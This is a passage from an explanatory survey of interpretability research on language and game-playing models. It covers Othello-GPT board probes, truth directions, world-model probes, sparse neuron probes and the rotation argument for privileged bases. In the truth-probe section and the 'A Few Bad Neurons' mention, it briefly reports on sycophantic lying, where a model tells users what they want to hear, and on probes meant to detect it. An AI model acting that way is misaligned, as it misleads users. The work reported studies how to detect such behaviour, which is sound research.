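Editing also became simpler, because Nanda and colleagues could add a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way reduced errors per position from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10, about as few as with gradient descent. Erasing a disc left 0.02. They also found directions that represent which discs the latest move had flipped, and subtracting one of these directions reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

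The board representation accounts for only part of the network's computation. From about the middle of the game, the network often has the right set of legal moves before the layer where the probes first read all 64 squares correctly. Editing the board representation still changes the network's moves late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has more than one way to compute legal moves.

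Later studies support the corrected account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes with relative labels work even on a one-layer Othello network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello and used an unsupervised method to match the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

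Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, added a baseline that the early studies lacked. Garg compares each probe with a floor, which is the score that a classifier can reach from simple facts about the input, and a ceiling, the best possible score. The useful quantity is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the floor is the accuracy of a classifier that is given who placed each disc but doesn't work out any flips. With the labels black, white and empty, the floor is 80% and the original linear probes reach only 74%, so their results were no evidence that the network tracks flips. With relative labels, the floor is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, covering 92% of the gap.

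The linear probes for colour failed because of the labels, and a researcher who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that this network barely represents the board. In general, a probe can fail because the network doesn't represent the feature well or because the labels are badly chosen. A researcher who tries enough labellings will also find one that works by luck, but the edits make that very unlikely here.

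### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games or being rewarded for human-like play. Unlike Othello-GPT, it is given the board and the rules, so the interesting probes are for concepts that a player would have to work out from a position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) found that probes could accurately predict many human concepts from the trained network's activations. Many of these concepts became predictable during the same period of training when AlphaZero's opening play developed fastest.

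Probes of this kind can find only concepts that someone has already named. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new concepts within the network, represented as sparse linear directions. The researchers kept the concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that were absent from human games, then worked with four leading grandmasters to check whether people could understand and apply them. This method depends less on labels but still assumes that each concept is a direction.

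### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 models encode the locations of places. They gave the models tens of thousands of place names and fitted a linear regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the residual stream at the last token of its name. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the predictions explain. The table also includes the baselines that Garg later calculated from the letter sequences in the names.

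| Places | Names | Linear probe, 7B model | Linear probe, 70B model | Nonlinear probe, 70B model | Floor from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The linear probes on the 70B model scored 0.84 for the death dates of historical figures, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, books and films, and 0.75 for the publication dates of news headlines. Nonlinear probes did little or no better on any of these. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

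The floors are surprisingly high because the spelling of names gives geographical clues. The world and US probes still cover 63% to 77% of the remaining gap, so their results hold. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's better score on New York as a hint that big enough models could form detailed maps of single cities, but that score, 0.36, is within the uncertainty around the floor and so doesn't support the idea.

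A probe could also score well on the world data if the model represented only which country a place is in. The probe would then supply the map itself, by giving each country's direction a weight equal to its latitude. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guesses would give 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving countries out raised the share from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models represent location itself, and it doesn't rule out a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

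They also intervened on a single neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracks release dates, fixing its activation while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19". Changing the fixed value changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. The model therefore uses some of this date information, but the test involved one neuron rather than the probe's direction.

### The truth of statements

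Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true along a linear direction, and that a probe fitted on one set of statements works on others. Garg's reanalysis supports the claim about transfer but not all the scores within a single set. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier given only the wording reaches 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when trained on statements about numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, that classifier scores 49%, no better than chance, while the probe scores 97%.

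Whether a probe works on new kinds of statements depends on the layer it was fitted on. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) describes probes fitted on simple factual statements, which were almost perfect on similar statements from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means that they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. This error, which can't be detected from accuracy on the original statements, disappeared in the middle layers. One possible explanation is that early layers encode whether the words in a statement belong together. "Paris" and "France" do, which gives the right answer for "Paris is in France" but the wrong one for "Paris is not in France".

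How well a truth probe transfers also depends on the kind of untruth. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama-3.3-70B transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe fitted on all the types together did well on every one, so there is a direction that works for all of them, though a probe fitted on one type may not find it. Base models represented sycophantic lying more like the other types than chat models did, so chat training seems to make these representations less similar.

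Researchers also use probes to detect errors in a model's own answers. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reviews this work and finds that probes fitted on one set of questions often transfer poorly to others. Other studies in the review found that paraphrases and typing errors can disrupt truth probes, and that fitting on varied data helps. Researchers disagree about whether models represent truth along a single direction or in a space of several dimensions that changes with the model's size and knowledge.

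Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes representing a proposition from having a particular attitude to it, such as believing it, wanting it to be true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Truth probes come closer to detecting belief than most probes do, but even a truth probe that transfers perfectly does not by itself show that the model believes the statements the probe classifies as true.

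### Physical quantities in world models

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will change, often in response to an action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes one that learns from pixels but predicts its own hidden vectors. Its developers fitted linear and nonlinear probes to these vectors to recover physical quantities. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) applies the same test to a successor in a simulated task where an agent pushes a block. With linear probes, the two models were about equal on the locations of the agent and the block, and the original was better on the block's angle. With nonlinear probes, the successor was better on all three, by a wide margin on the angle. The successor had stored the angle in a form less accessible to linear probes, so anyone using only those probes would have thought it had partly lost that information.

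Angles also need careful labels, because a pointer at 359 degrees is almost in the same position as one at 1 degree, but the two labels are far apart. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which covers simulated pendulums, carts and robot arms, avoids this problem by fitting separate probes for the sine and cosine of each angle. It also compares each probe's error to that of a nonlinear probe with shuffled targets, which gives a baseline for judging errors in degrees or centimetres.

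Large video models differ in which physical quantities a probe can read. *RigidBench* (2026) found that in Wan, a video generator, a linear probe could read an object's position and whether it was touching something from the first block, but read orientation and velocity poorly at every depth. Interventions showed that Wan depends on directions aligned with position. The paper contrasts Wan with V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting hidden representations of masked parts of a video. Earlier probes of V-JEPA 2 found speed and acceleration in early layers and the direction of motion at intermediate depth. The studies used different units of analysis, so the contrast is only suggestive.

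Liu (*Probing the Latent World*, 2026) converted V-JEPA 2's vectors into eight discrete symbols and tested whether the symbols' frequencies differed between kinds of action. The frequencies did differ, but the symbols carried at most 0.12 bits of information about the kind of action, out of a possible three. Liu used the kinds of action as stand-ins for physical quantities, so the result is weak evidence that the model represents those quantities.

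### What is readable, where, and what probes missed

Linear probes can read both categories, such as the owner of an Othello disc, and continuous quantities, such as latitude. Properties that take more computation to derive from the input seem to become readable in later layers. In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention step, since this requires only knowing which moves have been played. Ownership also depends on every flip so far, and probes for it keep improving until near the end of the network. Word endings and the positions of objects are readable early, geographical coordinates and the truth of negated statements take until about the middle, and image classes are easiest to read at the last block. Properties can also become harder to read in later layers, as lexemes do, so a probe at one layer can miss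 a property that is easy to read at another.

The failures have different causes and remedies. Reading disc colour required new labels, and reading the block's angle required a nonlinear probe. The models may have learned too little about places in New York. Truth probes that fail on a new kind of statement often need more varied training examples.

High probe accuracy can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg found that a classifier using only the words of the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the probe scores whether the model represents them.

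## How many neurons a feature occupies

A linear probe can put weight on every neuron in a layer, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the feature takes up one neuron or a thousand. Researchers therefore fit *k*-sparse probes, which can use at most *k* neurons. They usually rank the neurons by relevance to the feature, fit a new probe on only the top *k*, and test it on held-out data. Repeating this for many values of *k* shows how accuracy changes as the probe uses more neurons. A single neuron is enough if accuracy is near its maximum at *k* = 1, but if accuracy is still rising at *k* = 500, the probe needs a large part of the layer.

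The curve shows how few neurons a probe needs to read a feature, which can be far fewer than the number that carry it. For example, if ten neurons all switch on for French text and nothing else, a probe needs only one of them to detect French.

### Searching for the best neurons

BERT keeps 768 numbers for each token at each layer. There are about 75 million ways to choose three of them and about 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so probably no method always finds it quickly, and researchers rely on shortcuts.

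The fastest shortcut is to score each neuron separately, for example by how much its average activation differs between texts with and without the feature. This can miss a neuron that is useful only in combination with another, as in this made-up example for the feature "is in French".

| Text | Sentences | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| English | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
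| French | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| French | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Difference between averages | | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ranking is A, C, B, but the best pair is A and B. A linear probe on A and C gets at most three of the four texts right. Neuron B responds only to length, so it is useless alone, but subtracting it from A cancels the effect of length and leaves 0 for English and 2 for French.

A greedy search can find such combinations, but it is slow because it adds one neuron at a time and refits the probe for every candidate. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) calculates that choosing 50 of BERT's 768 neurons this way takes about 37,000 probes, with 768 for the first choice, 767 for the second, and so on. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, avoided the refitting by modelling the activations as a multivariate Gaussian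 (a bell curve in many dimensions). Dropping coordinates from a fitted Gaussian gives the correct Gaussian for the rest, so one fit is enough for every subset. The Gaussian method works badly for neurons whose activations don't follow a bell curve.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) compared several selection methods by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe finds). Averaged over many features and models, the neuron with the largest difference between averages scored 0.832, and a random neuron scored 0.573. With eight neurons, the same ranking scored 0.890, the best method 0.906, and random neurons 0.755. The ranking took about 0.3 seconds. An algorithm that searches for a provably optimal subset took 53 seconds and scored 0.902, though it often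 hit its one-minute time limit. Cases like neurons A and B therefore seem to lower the simple ranking's score only slightly in practice.

### Good rankings and good classifiers

If a probe does badly with 50 neurons, the ranking may have put the wrong ones first, or the probe may have used the right ones poorly. Antverg and Belinkov (*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, 2021) objected that earlier studies confused these two possibilities by using the same probe to rank the neurons and to test the ranking. They separated the two by testing every ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. The rankings came from the linear probe's weights, the Gaussian probe's greedy search, and differences between averages, which need no probe. They also tested each ranking in reverse and a random order.

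The tests covered 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT. In almost half of them, every ranking of neurons beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one classifier could do better with random or even reverse-ranked neurons than the other did with its top-ranked ones. The Gaussian classifier sometimes won these comparisons, apparently by memorising words, since its selectivity was lower, and sometimes lost them because the activations were not Gaussian. With few neurons, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian classifier's ranking than with its own. The number of neurons a feature appears to occupy therefore depends on the classifier as well as the network, so counts from studies with different classifiers are hard to compare.

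Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons at the top of each ranking. Setting neurons to zero revealed little, because in layer 2 they could usually zero about 400 of the 768 without affecting the model's word predictions. Shifting neurons toward their average for another label worked much better. For grammatical gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 made the model predict the right word in the wrong gender 37% of the time, while zeroing the same 50 never did. The shifts were large, up to eight times the difference between the averages. The ranking by differences between averages usually worked best here, though it was seldom best for probing. The neurons best for reading a feature thus only partly overlap with the ones the model uses.

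### Early counts, from one neuron to hundreds

Sentiment is the best-known feature with its own neuron. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews, without any sentiment labels. When they used its activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, a threshold on one unit was 92.30% accurate, compared with 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096. Fixing that unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews changed their tone, so the network uses it, although the negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences. Sentiment probably helps to predict more of the text in product reviews than in most other writing, so training on reviews was unusually likely to make the network track it.

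Grammatical features usually take more neurons. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) ranked the 2,000 neurons of a recurrent translation network by a linear probe's weights. For each label, it counted how many top neurons made up 25% of the total weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen neurons each, question adverbs such as "when" took fewer than ten, and the months of the year took a couple. Of the ten words that most activated one month neuron, nine were months and the other was "presidential".

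Dalvi and colleagues retrained a probe on the top 10% of neurons, and it identified English parts of speech with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 93.5% using all the neurons. The bottom 10% still reached 80.6%, so the information was concentrated in some neurons but present in most. However, giving each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6%, more than the probe on the top 10% of neurons. The probe may therefore have relied largely on word identity. That would also explain why small, closed word classes needed so few neurons, since they contain fewer words to recognise.

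Later studies found similar patterns in transformers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) found that word forms took fewer neurons than syntax, and that features were more localised in XLNet than in BERT. *Post-hoc analysis of Arabic transformer models* (2022) found that 5% to 10% of the neurons were enough, and that personal pronouns again took fewer than past-tense verbs. Contextual models may also spread features more than older ones. Across 36 languages, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that BERT needed more dimensions for grammatical properties than fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector.

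In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) counted filters instead of neurons in AlexNet, an image classifier. A filter is a detector that the network applies at every position in an image. They probed the network for 1,189 concepts using two tasks: deciding whether an image contains a concept, and marking the pixels that show it. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 filters, accuracy at the first task levelled off at about 15 filters for scenes and by 50 for most other kinds of concept. Marking pixels took 8 filters for materials and for parts of objects, 16 for whole objects, and 128 for colours. The figure of 8 is less certain because accuracy fell when they added more filters, which they attribute to unstable training.

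A weighted combination of that layer's filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 88% of concepts on the first task and 76% on the second. Most of the exceptions on the first task had 20 or fewer training images, so overfitting can explain them. Combinations helped even more in networks trained without image labels. Fong and Vedaldi warn that looking only at the images that activate a filter most strongly makes single filters seem better than they are. For example, the best "dog" filter marked no part of the dog correctly in many ordinary dog images.

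### Sparse probes on seven language models

In the broadest count for language models, Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features in ten categories, including parts of speech, programming languages, compound words and facts about people. They counted neurons inside the MLP layers, where the activation function makes features more likely to line up with single neurons, whereas most earlier studies counted coordinates of a layer's output. They started each probe with 256 neurons, then repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights and refitted the probe until one neuron was left.

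**Compound words.** The researchers chose 21 phrases, such as "social security", that mean something different from their separate words. The negative examples contained only one of the two words, so a neuron that responded to "social" or "security" alone could not tell them apart from the phrase. Many single neurons made this distinction almost perfectly. On a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model activated for both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

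Three neurons in one early layer show how the model can still tell phrases apart. Each responds to "social security", but each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. With invented numbers, "social security" might give activations of (2, 2, 2), while two other phrases give (4, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2). No threshold on a single neuron separates "social security" from both other phrases, but a threshold on the sum of the three activations does, because "social security" totals 6 and the others total 4 each. In the real model, this sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase observed. Gurnee and colleagues believe this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

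Their argument also requires that neurons matter more than arbitrary directions, since otherwise a rotation could produce the same pattern. They therefore compared the 50 best neurons in several early layers with the 50 best directions from a random set, and found that the neurons detected the phrases better. This supports their interpretation, but the case for superposition also assumes, plausibly, that the model represents more phrases and names than it has neurons.

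**Languages and types of text.** Features that describe a whole passage often had a neuron that seemed to respond to nothing else, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron responded to French text, and another to code in the programming language Go. The word "return" appears in many programming languages, but it activated the Go neuron only in Go code. In the 70-million-parameter model, fixing the French neuron at zero increased the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron of this type increased the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 MLP neurons, compared with about 12,000 in the smaller one, so each neuron is a much smaller part of it, and other neurons may do some of the same work.

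Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that these neurons have only one meaning. The French neuron also responds to French names in English text, and a rare second meaning could easily go unnoticed among billions of tokens. A high F1 score doesn't prove it either. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw data. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score much.

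**Widely spread features.** Probes limited to a few neurons did poorly at detecting false statements. Accuracy kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% at the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even the 1,024-neuron probe detected something like surprise at an unexpected ending rather than falsehood. Prefixes and suffixes were also hard to read from a few neurons, perhaps because the token's embedding already identifies them.

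On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per feature, but this didn't hold for every kind of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated, while parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some very simple features, such as capitalisation, were most concentrated in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that size has two opposing effects. A larger model can have dedicated neurons for rarer features, but it can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. For example, it might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one for all text in capitals. A probe for "all capitals" then needs more neurons.

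### Newer and larger models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) fitted sparse probes to models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks from Kantamneni et al. (2025), on subjects such as sentiment, code and factual recall. The table gives the average AUROC at the best layer for each task.

| Model | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons |
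|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.909 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 |

A single neuron is enough to score well on these tasks, and it scores higher in larger models. Using 16 neurons instead of one raises the score by nearly the same amount at every model size, between 0.042 and 0.049. So features are easier to read in larger models, but they aren't clearly concentrated in fewer neurons. All the scores are slightly too high because Shabalin and Piotrowski used the test data to pick the best layer.

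They also repeated the compound-word experiment with 1,500 phrases. In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for one neuron and between 0.98 and 0.99 for eight. But the text that activated each phrase's best neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase, so a neuron can help a probe detect a phrase while responding more strongly to something else. For Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the strongest example contained the phrase in 20% of cases. That model is a mixture of experts, which has many small MLPs in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token. Together, these MLPs have about 90,000 neurons per layer, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. The result fits the idea that models with more neurons can dedicate more of them to rare features, but it is only suggestive because the two models differ in other ways too.

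How specific a neuron seems also depends on which of its activations are examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model sample texts for two neurons and asked it to match a new text to one of the neurons. It did well when the samples came from each neuron's strongest activations, and noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

Other researchers have recently measured how many neurons a model uses for a task. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 of the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer. Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that small sets of MLP neurons can sometimes explain a model's behaviour as well as equally small sets of features from learned dictionaries. But models still use shared neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red",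 it activated three neurons with several meanings each, and none dedicated to red.

In *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe for sycophancy on the residual stream of Gemma 2 had thousands of tiny weights and no large ones. This is consistent with the feature being spread across most coordinates, although a probe's weights also depend on how its designers penalise large weights.

### When several neurons are needed

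Suppose no single neuron identifies athletes well, but a probe using five neurons does. Gurnee and colleagues warn that this does not prove superposition, because the feature may instead be a union of narrower features or a combination of broader ones.

In a union, each neuron might respond to the players of one sport. If a dataset has equal numbers of athletes from five sports, a perfect baseball neuron detects athletes with a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, for an F1 of 0.33. A probe scores 0.57 with two such neurons, 0.75 with three, 0.89 with four and 1 with five. F1 rises steadily as neurons are added, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning.

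We can test for a union by checking which neurons activate together. If the five neurons divide the athletes by sport, each athlete activates only one of them. If "is an athlete" is in superposition, several neurons should activate for the same athlete, as the three neurons do for "social security". Precision and recall provide another clue. A neuron for part of a union has high precision and low recall, whereas all the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision.

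Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that responded to the names of particular types of athlete. When they averaged each neuron's activation for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of the neurons responded to anything connected with a sport, and the hockey neuron seemed to be a Canada neuron. The original data contained only athletes, so neither pattern could have appeared in it.

Co-activation can't distinguish superposition from a combination of broader features. A model could represent "living female footballer" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. All three would activate for every living female footballer, as they would in superposition. Each neuron alone would also have high recall and low precision, since the neuron for women activates for all women, not only footballers. Several noisy copies of a single feature would activate together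 too.

A researcher can then look at what activates each neuron when the others are inactive. Those inputs should have something in common in a combination, such as being about women, but should be unrelated in superposition. By this standard, the evidence for superposition is fairly strong for "social security", because the other phrases that activated the neurons had no obvious connection and the negative examples ruled out neurons that respond to just "social" or "security".

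What counts as related is still a matter of judgement. Fong and Vedaldi describe an AlexNet filter that responds to sheep, horses and cows. It seems to detect a single feature, the torso of a grazing animal, but it would look like a shared filter if each animal were counted as a separate feature. A model can also build a feature over several layers, and a sparse probe on one layer would miss the neurons in the others.

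## Rotation, activation functions and the optimiser: what ties features to coordinates

Counting the neurons that carry a feature is informative only if neurons differ in some way from the other directions in a layer. If every operation on a layer is linear, they need not differ, and a feature can spread over all the coordinates even when the layer has more than enough dimensions for its features. Activation functions make neurons differ from other directions. Adam, the optimiser (the rule for updating weights) that most developers use to train language models, also does this, though less obviously.

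### Rotating a layer without changing the network

Each block of a transformer reads from the residual stream by multiplying the activation vector *h* by a matrix *A*, and writes to the stream by adding the output of another matrix, *B*. Take any rotation *R*, and let *R*ᵀ be the rotation that undoes it. Now replace every reading matrix *A* with *AR*ᵀ and every writing matrix *B* with *RB*. The stream then holds *Rh* instead of *h*, but each block still receives the same numbers as before:

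(*AR*ᵀ)(*Rh*) = *Ah*

If we also rotate the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and final vectors into predictions, the network's output stays the same for every input. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) uses this argument to explain why the individual coordinates of a residual stream should have no special meaning. The argument works for any invertible matrix, but rotations are easiest to picture because they preserve lengths and angles.

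Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "is in French" along (1, 0) and "mentions a dog" along (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. A rotation by 45° maps each vector (*x*, *y*) to ((*x* − *y*)/√2, (*x* + *y*)/√2). The last column of the table shows the result of applying a ReLU after the rotation.

| Text | Before rotation | After rotation | After rotation and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
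| English, no dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| French, no dog | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| English, dog | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0.71) |
| French, dog | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| English, dog feature twice as strong | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |

After the rotation, both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. For example, the second neuron has the same value for a French text without a dog as for an English text with one. The layer has still lost no information, because the sum of the two neurons' values, multiplied by 0.71, gives the French feature, and the second value minus the first, scaled the same way, gives the dog feature. A linear probe on both neurons works as well as before, and so does the next layer.

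The spreading becomes much more extreme with more dimensions. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so in *d* dimensions they average 1/*d*, and a typical coordinate of a random unit vector has a magnitude of about 1/√*d*. In a residual stream with 1,280 coordinates, that is about 0.028, and even the largest coordinate is usually only about 0.1.

If all rotations of the residual stream work equally well, nothing in training favours the rare ones that align features with coordinates. We should therefore expect features to be spread across many coordinates by default. Many of the studies that counted neurons in BERT used the coordinates of a layer's output, and rotation alone could explain much of the spread they found.

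### How an activation function breaks the symmetry

A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating its input vector changes its output. In the table's last column, the French text that mentions a dog has the same vector as the English text with the stronger dog feature. Every later layer therefore gives the same output for both texts, so no change to the later weights can compensate for the rotation.

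In general, a later layer can compensate for a matrix *M* applied before an activation function *σ* only if some other matrix *N* has the same effect afterwards:

*σ*(*Mh*) = *N* *σ*(*h*) for every *h*

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which matrices satisfy this condition for several activation functions. For the ReLU, the matrix can only reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. For example, doubling a neuron's input doubles its output, and halving the corresponding weights in the next layer cancels the change. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, the matrix can only reorder the neurons. Without an activation function, every invertible matrix satisfies the condition.

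The neurons in a ReLU layer, unlike the coordinates of a purely linear layer, form a privileged basis because none of the changes of coordinates that a ReLU allows mixes one neuron with another.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested how much of what two networks share is tied to individual neurons. They trained pairs of small image classifiers from different random starting weights, then used a joining layer to connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When the joining layer could apply any linear map plus an offset, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals, which scored about 91%. When it could only reorder and rescale neurons, accuracy fell by less than about ten points at all but one layer tested. Many neurons in one network therefore have a rough counterpart in the other, but the drop suggests that the networks also share patterns that they spread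 differently across their neurons.

A privileged basis allows features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will, so whether they do has to be tested by experiment.

### Comparing neurons with random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues argued that neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. They collected the images that most strongly activated a single neuron, then did the same for a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons. In both cases, the images in a set clearly resembled one another. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. They found similar results in AlexNet. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. But they judged the resemblance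 by eye and looked only at the top few images for each direction.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score calculated over a whole dataset. They combined several collections of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, mostly marked pixel by pixel, including colours, materials, objects and parts of objects. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared these with the regions labelled for each concept, dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if this ratio was above 0.04. The threshold is low, since two regions of 100 pixels each pass if they share eight, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds led to the same conclusions.

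They applied this method to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. When they rotated the layer's 256 neurons at random, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If the neurons had been no different from random directions, the count would have stayed about the same.

The rotation preserves all the information in the layer, because a counter-rotation at the start of the next layer restores the network's original predictions. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.7% with a random rotation between the two parts and 51.9% without one. A network's accuracy is therefore very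 weak evidence of whether its neurons match human concepts.

Szegedy and colleagues probably reached the opposite conclusion because they looked only at the strongest activations. Zhou and colleagues found that some random combinations of neurons, including one for heads, seemed very consistent in the images that activated them most, but across the whole dataset they matched the concept less well than the best single neuron did.

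In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in text. They ranked sentences by how strongly they activated neuron 221, one coordinate of BERT's final layer. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels showed characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have formed a clear but wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

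To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Across four datasets, neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble each other. Each dataset also covers its own region of the space, so the furthest cluster changes with the dataset.

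BERT applies no activation function to the coordinates in the study, so by the rotation argument, neurons and random directions should do equally well. The result fits this prediction but is weak evidence for it, because a test that finds patterns in 82% of random directions could easily miss a real difference.

Godfrey and colleagues tested the role of the activation function more directly by repeating the Network Dissection experiment on three image classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU to the output of each block, rotation reduced the number of interpretable neurons, as it had in AlexNet. In a version of ResNet-50 they trained without that ReLU, rotating the block outputs did not reduce the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point, rotation increased it.

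The two networks without the ReLU also had far fewer interpretable neurons to begin with, as we would expect if the ReLU causes features to line up with neurons. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so the modified ResNet-50 is the better evidence.

A ReLU isn't enough to make neurons interpretable, however. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's activations during training. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (50.5% against 50.0%) but had considerably fewer interpretable neurons. They suggest that standardising the activations makes it easier for training to rotate the features away from the neurons, though they did not test this.

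### Outlier dimensions in the residual stream

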